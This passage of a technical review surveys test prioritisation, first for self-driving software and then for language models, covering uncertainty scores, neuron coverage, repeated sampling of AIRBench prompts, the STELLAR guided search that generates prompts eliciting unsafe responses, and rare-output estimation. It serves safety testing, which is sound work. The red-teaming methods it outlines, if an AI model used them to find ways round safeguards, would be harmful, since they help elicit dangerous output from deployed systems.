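More recent systems plan a path instead of a single steering angle, and the choice of error measure matters a lot for them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected other groups' published results for systems tested both on recorded drives and in a simulator. For seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had a weak, statistically insignificant rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score in the simulator. For eight systems, a score based on whether the planned path led to collisions, left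 the road or made too little progress had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score.

Even this score was sometimes wrong about safety. Of the eight systems, SafeDrive had the best collision record on recorded data and came third overall, but it came only fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly, which is doubtful because they also say that the protocol behind these results measures slow driving separately. *iPad* (2025) reports a similar pattern across 20 saved versions of one system. Versions with better collision scores on recorded data tended to drive worse in the simulator, perhaps because recorded drivers can't react to the car as real ones do.

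All these correlations compare whole systems, or versions of one system. To rank scenarios, a tester needs to know which drives will go wrong for a single system, and a score that compares systems well may not show that. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats scores on recorded data as indirect evidence and recommends combining them with tests in a simulator where other traffic reacts.

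The simulator score in these studies weights failures by kind, though crudely. It multiplies the share of the route completed by 0.50 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle and 0.70 for each red light run. Running two red lights therefore multiplies the score by 0.49, a slightly larger penalty than for hitting a pedestrian.

### Predicting failures during a drive

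A run-time misbehaviour predictor monitors a network while it drives and warns when the car seems about to fail. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) does this with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. Its tests covered more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures, caused by difficult conditions or by deliberate damage to the network. The uncertainty scores predicted most failures several seconds ahead. They detected 6–15% more failures than two earlier predictors, SelfOracle, which looks for images unlike the training data, and ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions the network relies on.

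Here a failure is an error in how the car drives, so the results are more relevant to safety than a count of wrong steering angles. A tester could also run such a predictor over recorded drives and review those with the strongest warnings first. But the warnings estimate how likely a failure is, not how severe it would be, so a car about to clip a traffic cone may trigger as strong a warning as one about to hit a child.

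### Ordering whole driving scenarios

Running a scenario in a simulator can take many minutes, so testers also rank scenarios before running them. SDC-Prioritizer (Birchler et al., 2021) uses 16 features of the road, such as its length and the number of left and right turns. A genetic algorithm searches for an order that runs varied and quick tests early. The method needs no results from earlier runs, and computing the order adds at most 0.45% to the time needed to run the tests.

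The better of the two versions of the paper's method took 25.5% less time than a random order to find failures, but only 3% less than a greedy method that repeatedly picks the most different road. In the first 20% of the running time, it found about 63 more failures than the greedy method. A test fails if the car breaks the lane-keeping requirement. The paper calls these failures safety-critical, but drifting over the line on an empty road counts as much as drifting into oncoming traffic would.

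SPECTRE, another search-based method, looks for collisions. *Identifying Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) describes it as using attributes such as speed, throttle and weather to calculate four properties of each scenario: how different it is from the others, how demanding it is, how likely a collision is, and what is known about collisions in it. A collision is usually worse than a lane departure, but a search for collisions doesn't distinguish minor ones, such as a scraped bumper, from those that kill a pedestrian.

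SDC-Scissor, the tool in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021), learns to recognize safe scenarios and skips them. This saves time, but it also skips unsafe scenarios that it misclassifies as safe, and these may produce the failures that testers least expect.

Several successors competed on the same task in 2025. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) reports results for five tools on 36 test suites, with 32,580 simulated tests in all. The tools could use 80% of each suite to prepare, then selected tests from the rest. The best tool was ITS4SDC. Of the tests it selected, 80% failed, compared with 38% for random selection.

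ITS4SDC selected about 68 of roughly 181 available tests per suite, and these averages imply that it found about four-fifths of all the failing ones. Its high failure rate therefore did not come from selecting only a few obvious cases. However, it did not clearly select more varied roads than the other tools or random selection, and the competition counted each failing test as one fault. The tests also had no obstacles or weather, which the organizers hope to add later.

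Other recent work still concentrates on the road. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) uses a network designed for sequences to select tests, and *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) also considers the car's motion. Ranking tests by such features can find the bends where a car leaves its lane, but not the plain grey trailer standing on a straight road.

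### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a network may fail to recognize a trailer even though the camera works and the software runs as designed. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and that its goal is for developers to shrink the set that is both unknown and hazardous.

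According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes two conditions for passing. The remaining risk must be below the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to particular road users. A car that consistently fails to detect people in wheelchairs therefore can't pass just because its average risk is low.

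Developers set the acceptance criteria themselves, based on their analysis of the hazards. The standard doesn't specify how many hazardous scenarios are tolerable or how often they may occur, but it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. The analysis of each hazard considers both severity and controllability, which is how well the people involved could avoid the harm.

A prioritized test set can help turn unknown hazards into known ones. Suppose a ranking leads an annotator to an image in which the network has labelled a grey trailer as road. One wrong label doesn't establish a hazard, because radar might still make the car brake. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how developers build test scenarios by combining a triggering condition with an operational situation. Here the trailer is the condition, and the situation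 might be a car approaching it at 80 km/h on a clear day. If the car doesn't brake in simulation, the developers have a known hazardous scenario and can assess its severity and try to remove its cause.

The number of hazards found this way is a poor measure of the remaining risk. A hundred scenarios in which the car brushes a kerb may matter less than one in which it hits a trailer. If the highest-ranked scenarios produce no crash, a developer can't apply the rule of three, because those scenarios aren't a random sample of ordinary driving. With importance sampling, a tester can look for hazards and estimate the remaining risk at the same time. The tester bases each scenario's chance of selection on its risk score, then reweights the harm observed in each scenario instead of the number of errors.

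*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that the standard requires developers to monitor vehicles after release, for instance to check whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. A fleet records far more driving than people can review, so ranking the recordings could help reviewers find new hazards.

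## Prioritizing tests for language models and agents

An image classifier outputs one list of class scores per image. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a softmax output over its whole vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. An answer of 200 tokens comes with 200 softmax outputs, each covering tens of thousands of tokens, so DeepGini has no single list of scores to use.

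### What uncertainty measures in text

A tester can compute the uncertainty at each token and average it over the answer, but much of that uncertainty concerns wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model might begin with "Paris", "The" or "It", each with probability one third. The entropy at the first token is then 1.10 nats, the same as for a classifier that assigns equal probability to three classes, even though all three openings lead to the right answer.

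Repeated sampling avoids this problem. The tester runs the same prompt ten times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree. Ten differently worded answers that all name Paris then count as full agreement. The method depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so ten runs reveal little.

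Either measure may fail to track harm. Suppose a user asks for help with a fraud and the model writes a well-written letter to the victim. The model should not have helped, but the letter may contain no factual mistakes, the model may give every token a high score, and all ten runs may produce similar letters.

Let *p* be the chance that a response to a given prompt is harmful. Two random responses then differ in harmfulness with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the DeepGini formula for two classes. This probability is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, and about 0.002 when *p* is either 0.001 or 0.999. A ranking by disagreement would therefore start with the prompts that the model sometimes helps with and sometimes refuses, and would put those it always helps with last, alongside those it always refuses.

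Text also has no single correct label, because a good answer can take many forms. Testers therefore usually replace the label with a judge, often a second language model that rates each response. Machine judging costs less than human labelling, so the budget shifts to generating responses and checking the judge.

Agents, which carry out a series of actions, add further difficulties. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful action, a task of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. If uncertainty is averaged over all 100 steps, high uncertainty at the one step that mattered would barely raise the average. The text of an action also may not show whether it did harm. For example, the harm from deleting a file depends on whether another copy exists.

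### Language models that still choose a class

The older methods carry over most easily when a language model works as a classifier. Asgari and colleagues tested 17 such models on three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), finding security vulnerabilities, and finding code that its own programmers had marked as needing repair (technical debt). They combined seven scores (four from the softmax output and three measures of surprise) with 12 ways of using a score to select inputs. They also tested random selection as a thirteenth strategy.

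The table gives the average number of failures among 200 selected inputs. (The paper calls these figures medians, but the random results match the averages that the models' accuracies imply.)

| Task | Random selection | DeepEST with confidence | DeepEST with DSA | Best combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone detection | 40.6 | 76.3 | 88.4 | 96.8 |
| Technical debt | 79.8 | 101.8 | 119.3 | 126.2 |
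| Vulnerabilities | 77.0 | 94.8 | 74.9 | 95.2 |

Confidence helped on all three tasks. DSA did better than confidence on two of them, but on the vulnerability task it found slightly fewer failures than random selection. The best strategy varied by task.

The gain on vulnerabilities was small because the detectors were already wrong on 38% of their inputs, which left little room for improvement. With two classes, the least certain predictions are wrong about half the time, so an uncertainty ranking should find at most about 100 failures in 200 inputs.

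Selecting inputs by uncertainty helped far more on an accurate model. One clone detector was right on 99% of its inputs, so labeling 200 random inputs would reveal about two failures. A scheme that samples inputs without replacement, in proportion to their uncertainty, found an average of 83.4 failures across the three clone detectors. The results varied so little that the scheme must have found close to 80 on the accurate detector too.

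Asgari and colleagues left out models that write code. They explain that existing scores apply to a single label and don't translate directly to a sequence of tokens. They add that a different definition of failure would have made their results hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Neuron coverage in language models

Neuron coverage doesn't need class scores, so a tester could apply it to a model that writes text. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried seven coverage measures on transformers including BERT, T5 and Llama. They counted the outputs of each layer's main components as neurons and averaged each neuron's activity over all input tokens.

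Their main experiment separates errors from mere novelty. They took up to 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, both with small changes such as a typing error. The model's prediction stayed correct for one version and became wrong for the other. They then measured how much each altered set added to the coverage of the originals.

The harmless and harmful changes added almost the same amount of coverage. For the Llama-type models, strong activation coverage rose by 0.218 with the harmless changes and by 0.226 with the harmful ones. Over all measures and model types, the harmful changes added only 0.32 percentage points more than the harmless ones, or 0.28 in another passage of the paper. Some of these differences were statistically significant, but they are too small for a tester to use, because a ranking by added coverage would place a harmless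 typing error nearly as high as one that changes the answer.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared sets of distinct texts with sets made from slightly altered copies of a few texts. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 44 of 55 comparisons (56 in the paper's summary). It was also higher for texts from two classes than for the same number of texts from one class in 30 of 33 comparisons. When they used coverage to guide test generation, the number of successful attacks rose by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction.

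All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the errors were wrong classifications, translations and summaries. The study does not establish whether harmful answers produce unusual activity, but it gives little reason to expect that they do, since even plain errors barely stood out from noise.

### Ranking prompts that have not failed yet

Some methods use only the text of the prompts. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) presents a method for testing prompt templates, which combine fixed instructions with a gap for each user's input. The method repeatedly picks the input furthest from all those already run. The best measure of distance used file compression, treating two texts as close if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. On 46 templates, running tests in this order revealed more failures within a limited budget. The method needs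 no access to the model, but it spreads tests evenly over harmless and dangerous inputs.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ranks prompts specifically for safety testing. Their premise is that one prompt can produce both safe and unsafe responses. A prompt that gives an unsafe response one time in five still passes five runs in a row 33% of the time.

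One study ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench five times each on two small open models. AIRBench organizes its prompts by the risks named in regulations and company policies. The study then ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs and used a separate set of 150 runs per prompt to find out which ones could fail.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe responses in 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
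| Unsafe responses in 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150 runs | 790 | 214 |
| Failing prompts in the top tenth of the ranking | 201 of 493 | 40 of 561 |

Five runs were enough to estimate the overall rate of unsafe responses, but they missed most of the prompts that could fail on Gemma and about half of those on Qwen. The prompts were ranked by a set of decision trees trained on the results of the first five runs. For each prompt, the trees received a vector representing its meaning and 35 simple features, such as length and reading difficulty. To keep the test fair, the researchers scored each prompt using trees trained only on prompts from other groups of intents.

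The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with 10% for a random tenth. A perfect ranking would have placed all of Gemma's failures in the top tenth, but only 62% of Qwen's, because only 493 prompts fit there. Test relative coverage was therefore about 0.41 for Qwen and 0.19 for Gemma.

A much simpler ranking did nearly as well on Qwen. It scored each prompt by its similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, and found 2.40 times as many failures as random selection, compared with 2.54 for the decision trees. Much of the benefit therefore comes from selecting inputs similar to known failures, as TestRank does for images. This doesn't help find prompts that fail for an unfamiliar reason and resemble none of the known failures.

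The failures also weren't extremely rare. A tester who runs a prompt 150 times has a 78% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 responses, but only a 14% chance if it occurs once in 1,000.

### How far to trust the judge

The results depend on how accurately the language model GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. One of the two researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the model's labels and agreed with it on 80%. The researcher confirmed 73 of the 90 responses that the model had labeled failures, but also rated as failures 19 of the 100 that it had labeled safe and coherent.

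Those 19 matter because, if the same share held for all responses, the true rate of unsafe responses would be near 20% for both models, and many hidden failures would have been visible in the first five runs. The sample probably isn't representative, because the judge flagged 45% of it and only a few per cent of all responses. But the check is too small to show how many failures the judge missed.

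False alarms are also a problem, because the judge has 150 chances to wrongly flag each prompt. Suppose Gemma never gave an unsafe answer to any of the 5,610 prompts, and the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 3,900. About 3.8% of the prompts would then show at least one failure, the same share the study found. Most flags in the human check were correct, so false alarms probably don't explain all the hidden failures. A prompt flagged only once in 150 runs is still worth checking before counting it as a failure.

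### Searching for new prompts

Ranking a pool of prompts can't reveal a failure that none of them triggers, so *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) generates prompts during testing.

1. Describe each prompt by a few features: its topic, its style (for instance polite or slangy) and small disturbances such as typing errors.
2. Have a language model write a prompt for each combination of features.
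3. Run the system under test and have a judge score the response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).
4. Keep the combinations with the lowest scores, recombine and alter them, and repeat until time runs out.

In the safety case study, each search ran for two hours on one of six language models. The share of STELLAR's prompts that produced an unsafe response ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B. On average, this share was 2.2 times that of the best competing method. The search looks for prompts that cause failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use.

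Such a search tends to keep producing prompts similar to those that have already caused failures. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with STELLAR-D, which keeps an archive of failures and rewards new prompts for being unlike them. It also regularly discards prompts that don't cause failures and draws random replacements. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

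The next table shows average results across the six language models in the new safety case study. To measure variety, the researchers grouped similar failures from all methods into clusters and counted how many clusters each method found failures in.

| Method | Failures per model | Share of clusters reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% |
| STELLAR-D | 115 | 60% |
| STELLAR-DS | 120 | 58% |
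| ASTRAL (covers combinations of features) | 82 | 48% |
| Four-way combinations of features | 83 | 61% |
| Random | 77 | 65% |

STELLAR-D, which adds diversity to STELLAR, found over 40% fewer failures but raised the cluster share by 8 to 10 points. The paper says that the difference in failure counts is not statistically relevant in this case study. That is hard to believe given results such as those on GPT-4o, where STELLAR averaged 216 failures with a spread of 17 and STELLAR-D averaged 96 with a spread of 9.

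Random testing reached the most clusters when the researchers compared equally large samples of failures from every method. They set the sample size to the smallest number of failures that any method had found, so the last column measures variety per failure. On GPT-OSS-120B, a sample of about 20 of STELLAR's 155 failures reached 25% of the clusters, while a similar sample from random testing reached 54%. Random testing gives the more useful set to someone who has time to read only 20 failures, but the table doesn't show which method is better for someone who can process all 155.

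The first STELLAR study appears to have counted all the failures that each method found. Random testing still reached more clusters than STELLAR on four of the six models, including DeepSeek-V3, where random testing reached 89% and STELLAR reached 79%. The two methods tied on GPT-4o, and STELLAR led by two percentage points on GPT-5-Chat. A guided search can therefore find many more failures than random testing and still miss some kinds that random testing finds.

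The judge's errors are a further risk in a guided search. Sorokin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which had an F1 score of 0.79 on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. (F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are real failures with the share of real failures that are flagged.) In random testing, the judge's errors appear at their natural rate. A search for low scores also favors harmless responses that the judge rates as unsafe, because the scores don't distinguish them from real failures. The judge's accuracy on ordinary responses may therefore overstate its accuracy on the responses that the search returns.

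Another case study, CarQA, comes closer to testing an agent. A language model receives requests, such as opening a window, and changes the state of a simulated car. One part of the test checks that the car's final state matches the request and that nothing else has changed. In the other part, a judge rates the model's written reply, including whether it confirms the action. A low score on either part counts as a failure, so the result depends partly on the model's own description of what it did. On an open-source version, STELLAR found 56 to 133 failures per model, compared with 16 to 40 for random testing. On an industrial prototype from BMW, guided search had a significant advantage with only one of three models. Each test is a single request, so the study doesn't cover harm that builds up over a long series of actions.

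### Outputs too rare to observe

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies failures that are unlikely to appear in a pool of test inputs or be found by a simple search. Wu and Hilton estimate how often a random input from a defined source makes a model output a particular token. They want estimates even for very rare outputs because a change in the inputs, especially one chosen by an attacker, can make the inputs that cause those outputs common.

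The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words. For each combination, they ran the model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost never produce the target token.

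One approach is importance sampling, guided by a search for inputs that make the token more likely. If the search finds no input that produces the token, the estimated probability stays at or near zero.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the output. Its main version splits the activity just before the final output into two parts, *a* and *b*. Suppose the target token appears only when both are unusually high, and each is high in one input in 1,000. Among 65,536 inputs, *a* and *b* are each high in about 66, but probably never in the same input. The method pairs every *a* with every *b*, which gives 4.3 billion artificial cases. Both are high in about 66 × 66 of them, or about one in a million.

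This is correct only if *a* and *b* are independent. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the method guarantees only that the two parts are uncorrelated, a weaker condition, so the estimate can be biased. If *a* and *b* tend to reach their extremes together, the true probability could be far above one in a million. The method also recombines activity from ordinary inputs, so if some trigger causes a kind of activity that never occurred in the 65,536 runs, no pairing will reproduce it.

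Wu and Hilton scored each estimate *q* against the true probability *p* with

loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Penalizing underestimates more is sensible when the output is dangerous. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because it might work when nobody can find an example of the output. Both results concern single tokens in very small models, a setting very different from harmful conversations.

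In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model's full response to a given prompt is harmful. They sample answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more readily, and weight each one by how much less likely the tested model is to write it. If 10 of 100 answers are harmful and each of those 10 is 1,000 times less likely under the tested model, the estimate is 10 × 0.001/100, or one in 10,000. A tester could rank prompts by these estimates even if the tested model had never given a harmful answer to any of them. But the estimate will usually be too low if the tested model gives a kind of harmful answer that the second model rarely produces.

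Both methods estimate a risk for inputs that the tester already has or can generate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) forecasts a model's behaviour over the much larger number of queries it receives after release. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour and extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the highest probability among 100,000 queries should be one in 1,000.

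Jones and colleagues compared two methods of extrapolation, one based on the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, and one that assumes the probabilities follow a log-normal curve. The log-normal method somewhat underestimated the highest probabilities, so it greatly underestimated how many queries would exceed a dangerous threshold. The Gumbel method predicted that number well for behaviours that had not appeared in testing. Because whole responses have tiny probabilities, this experiment instead used the probability of keywords that indicate the behaviour. A tester has to name the behaviour in advance. The forecast also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, which may not hold once people start looking for ways around a model's safeguards.

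### From counting failures to weighing harm

Of the methods in these ranking and search studies, only STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS explicitly search for new kinds of failure, and none weights failures by the harm they would cause. In CarQA, for example, failing to switch on the headlights counts no more than failing to open a window.

Part of the difficulty is measurement. AIRBench allows three scores for a response, but the judge matched the human on only 49% of the 200 responses when it had to choose among three levels. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore used only the distinction between failure and no failure. They also tested 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection with a finer scale:

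score = (1 − *r*) × (*c* + *s* − 2) / 8

where *r* is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and *c* and *s* rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. This measures how fully the model helped. A detailed plan for petty vandalism and a detailed plan for a murder would both score 1. To get from this score to severity, a tester would have to multiply it by a weight for the harm that the request aims at.

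Weighting failures by severity could reverse a ranking. Suppose prompt A produces an insult in 30% of responses, with a severity of 1, and prompt B produces dangerous instructions in one response in 1,000, with a severity of 10,000. The expected harm per response is 0.3 for A and 10 for B. Five runs of each prompt have an 83% chance of revealing a failure for A and a 0.5% chance for B, so a tester who prioritizes prompts by observed failures will almost always study A first. To rank B higher, the tester needs an estimate of B's small failure probability, for instance from importance sampling, and a judge that wrongly flags far fewer than one in 1,000 harmless responses.
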